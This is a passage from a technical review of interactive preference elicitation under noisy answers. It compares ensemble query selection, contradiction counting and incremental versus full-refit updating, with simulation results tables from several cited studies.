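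To measure uncertainty, they fit 25 sets of weights from different random starting points. An option scores well if its average predicted utility is high or if the predictions vary widely across the 25 sets, and this variation counts for less as the questionnaire goes on. The computer picks high-scoring options from a pool of 10,000 that it prepared in advance, so choosing a query takes a few thousandths of a second in most tasks. But all 25 sets are fitted to the same answers, so a wrong answer can bias them all in the same direction.

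Defresne and colleagues object that, with the polyhedral method, inconsistent answers would leave the polyhedron empty. That can happen when a method adds inequalities from arbitrary comparisons, but not when every cut passes through the polyhedron.

One of their experiments tested whether keeping the answers is worthwhile. One version refitted the weights to all the answers so far after each new one, while the other made a single small correction after each answer and never used that answer again. They ran each version on 20 simulated users who made errors, with 100 rounds of queries per user. Regret is given as a percentage of the best option's utility, and a user counts as satisfied if they are indifferent between the best option and the recommended one.

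| Task | Choice of queries | Update | Final regret | Queries to reach 10 percent regret | Satisfied users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Configuring a computer | New method | Small corrections | 4.9% | 70 | 60% |
| Configuring a computer | New method | Full refit | 2.2% | 50 | 80% |
| Configuring a computer | Earlier method | Small corrections | 8.2% | 90 | 65% |
| Configuring a computer | Earlier method | Full refit | 8.6% | 47 | 50% |
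| Planning a route | New method | Small corrections | 0.6% | 24 | 100% |
| Planning a route | New method | Full refit | 0.5% | 20 | 100% |
| Planning a route | Earlier method | Small corrections | 1.7% | 39 | 90% |
| Planning a route | Earlier method | Full refit | 1.4% | 25 | 100% |

Refitting led to an acceptable recommendation sooner in all four comparisons. When the queries were chosen by the earlier method, refitting nearly halved the number of queries needed to configure a computer. The final recommendations were better in three comparisons and slightly worse in the fourth. There were only 20 users, so a difference of 15 percentage points amounts to three people.

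The choice of queries mattered at least as much. When the algorithm selected queries only for disagreement and ignored predicted quality, final regret in the computer task rose from 2.2 to 8.0 percent. In the routing task, Defresne and colleagues required the two options in each query to come from different clusters. Without this rule, 98 percent of the pairs were near-duplicates and only 40 percent of users were satisfied in the end.

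### Counting mistakes

A much simpler measure of misfit is the number of answers that a set of weights contradicts. In *Interactive preference elicitation under noisy preference models*, Escamocher, Pourkhajouei and colleagues (2025) draw several thousand sets of weights at random before the first query, then update each set's count of contradictions after every answer. They treat a set as plausible if its count is within two of the lowest. The computer asks the respondent to compare options that different plausible sets rank first, and stops when all the plausible sets rank the same option first.

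The allowance is relative to the best fit, so the researcher doesn't have to guess in advance how many mistakes the respondent will make. The computer also keeps counting the answers contradicted by sets that are no longer plausible, so those sets can become plausible again. In the example of one attribute against another, values of w between 0.5 and 0.5625 contradict none of the four answers given under the polyhedral method, and the true value contradicts one. The plausible values run from 0 to 0.75.

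Escamocher and colleagues calculate how quickly answers distinguish a wrong set of weights from the true one. Suppose the two sets predict different answers to k queries, and each answer has a probability ρ of being wrong. The wrong set then mispredicts k(1 − 2ρ) more answers than the true set on average, with a standard deviation of 2√(kρ(1 − ρ)). For ten such queries and an error rate of 10 percent, the average gap is 8 and the standard deviation is 1.9. One early wrong answer reduces the gap by two, but later answers soon make up for it.

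They compared the new method with a Bayesian one and with minimax regret based on hard constraints, using 1,000 options and 100 simulated respondents who gave a wrong answer 10 percent of the time. The new method appears twice because they tried two ways of choosing queries. One compares the options that the most plausible sets rank first, and the other splits the plausible sets as evenly as possible.

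| Method | Queries, 3 attributes | Best option found | Queries, 6 attributes | Best option found | Seconds per query, 6 attributes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Counting, most popular options | 10.7 | 100% | 35.9 | 100% | 0.04 |
| Counting, even split | 11.6 | 100% | 28.4 | 100% | 4.8 |
| Bayesian | 12.1 | 97% | 35.9 | 100% | 5.5 |
| Minimax regret, hard constraints | 4.6 | 60% | 16.7 | 28% | 3.7 |

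Minimax regret asked fewer than half as many queries as the most popular options version, but it often stopped with the wrong recommendation. With three attributes, it succeeded 60 percent of the time, close to the 62 percent chance that 4.6 answers in a row are all correct. Counting mistakes did as well as the Bayesian method, and its faster version took less than a hundredth of the time per query.

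The allowance of two becomes too small at higher error rates. In tests with four attributes, the method found the best option every time at error rates up to 15 percent, but only 94 percent of the time at 20 percent and 88 percent at 25 percent. Escamocher and colleagues prove that a larger allowance can make a wrong recommendation as unlikely as desired, provided that errors are independent and less common than correct answers. The proof also requires at least one of the random sets to rank every pair of options as the respondent does, and they acknowledge that this is not guaranteed in practice.

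The simulated respondents were equally likely to err on easy and hard comparisons, which suits a method that counts every mistake equally. This method, like the limit on reversed answers, is less suitable if most errors occur on close comparisons.

### Updating without the old answers

A website that learns from clicks may have too many customers and clicks to refit everything each time. Wei and Liu (2025), in *Personalized fund recommendation with dynamic utility learning*, model customers who browse pages of investment funds and click on the ones they prefer. Their system learns incrementally and uses an ε-greedy rule, which usually shows the funds that currently look best but tries others with a small probability ε. These occasional trials help correct mistakes, because a customer can't click on a fund that the system never shows.

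An incremental method can carry the earlier answers forward inside its objective function. For example, it can choose the partworths that minimise

misfit of the new answer + μ × squared distance from the previous estimate

The previous estimate stands in for all the answers behind it, and μ determines how much they count.

In the example with the squared misfit, the new estimate is exactly what a full refit would give if μ equals the number of the current query, because an average can be updated from the old average and the number of values in it. With several partworths, the researcher also has to store a matrix that records which directions the queries have tested. With the logistic or hinge misfit, no such shortcut is exact in general, because an old answer's influence depends on the current estimate, and recalculating it requires the answer, which the method no longer stores.

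Storing the old answers also lets a researcher correct or remove the affected ones if, for example, a respondent explains after 20 queries that they misread the price. The researcher can also add an attribute to the model, re-estimate the error rate, or test how much the result depends on the first answer. With only a few dozen answers from one person, there is little reason to discard them. The full refit by Defresne and colleagues added about half a second to each round in a routing task with 20 cities.

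Incremental updating can adapt faster when preferences change. Suppose the estimate is at 0.6 after 20 answers, and the respondent's w then falls to 0.30. A full refit with the squared misfit gives each new answer a smaller share of the average than the last, so it would take 37 refusals in a row to bring the estimate down to 0.30. Incremental updating with μ fixed at 5 moves the estimate by 0.05 per answer, so six refusals would be enough.

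The fixed μ is a drawback when preferences are stable, because the estimate never settles. Every answer moves it by 0.05, however many came before. The estimate recovers quickly from an early mistake, but a mistake on the last query moves it as far as a mistake on the first.

A researcher can get similar flexibility from stored answers by giving older ones less weight, as in the Bayesian approach. If an answer's weight shrinks by 10 percent with each new query, one from 20 queries ago counts about an eighth as much as the newest. The researcher can change this rate later and refit, which an incremental method cannot do.

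Chen and Liu assume that one utility function lies behind all the answers, and leave preferences that vary with circumstances to later work. If a respondent's preferences changed halfway through, their method would tend to settle on a compromise between the old and new ones, treat the disagreement as response error, and so overestimate σ. If the answers are stored, the researcher can check for this by fitting the first and second halves separately and seeing whether each fit predicts its own half much better than a joint fit does. Either a change of mind or a misunderstanding cleared up partway through would produce that pattern, and the researcher would have to ask the respondent which it was. A few scattered mistakes would not usually produce it.
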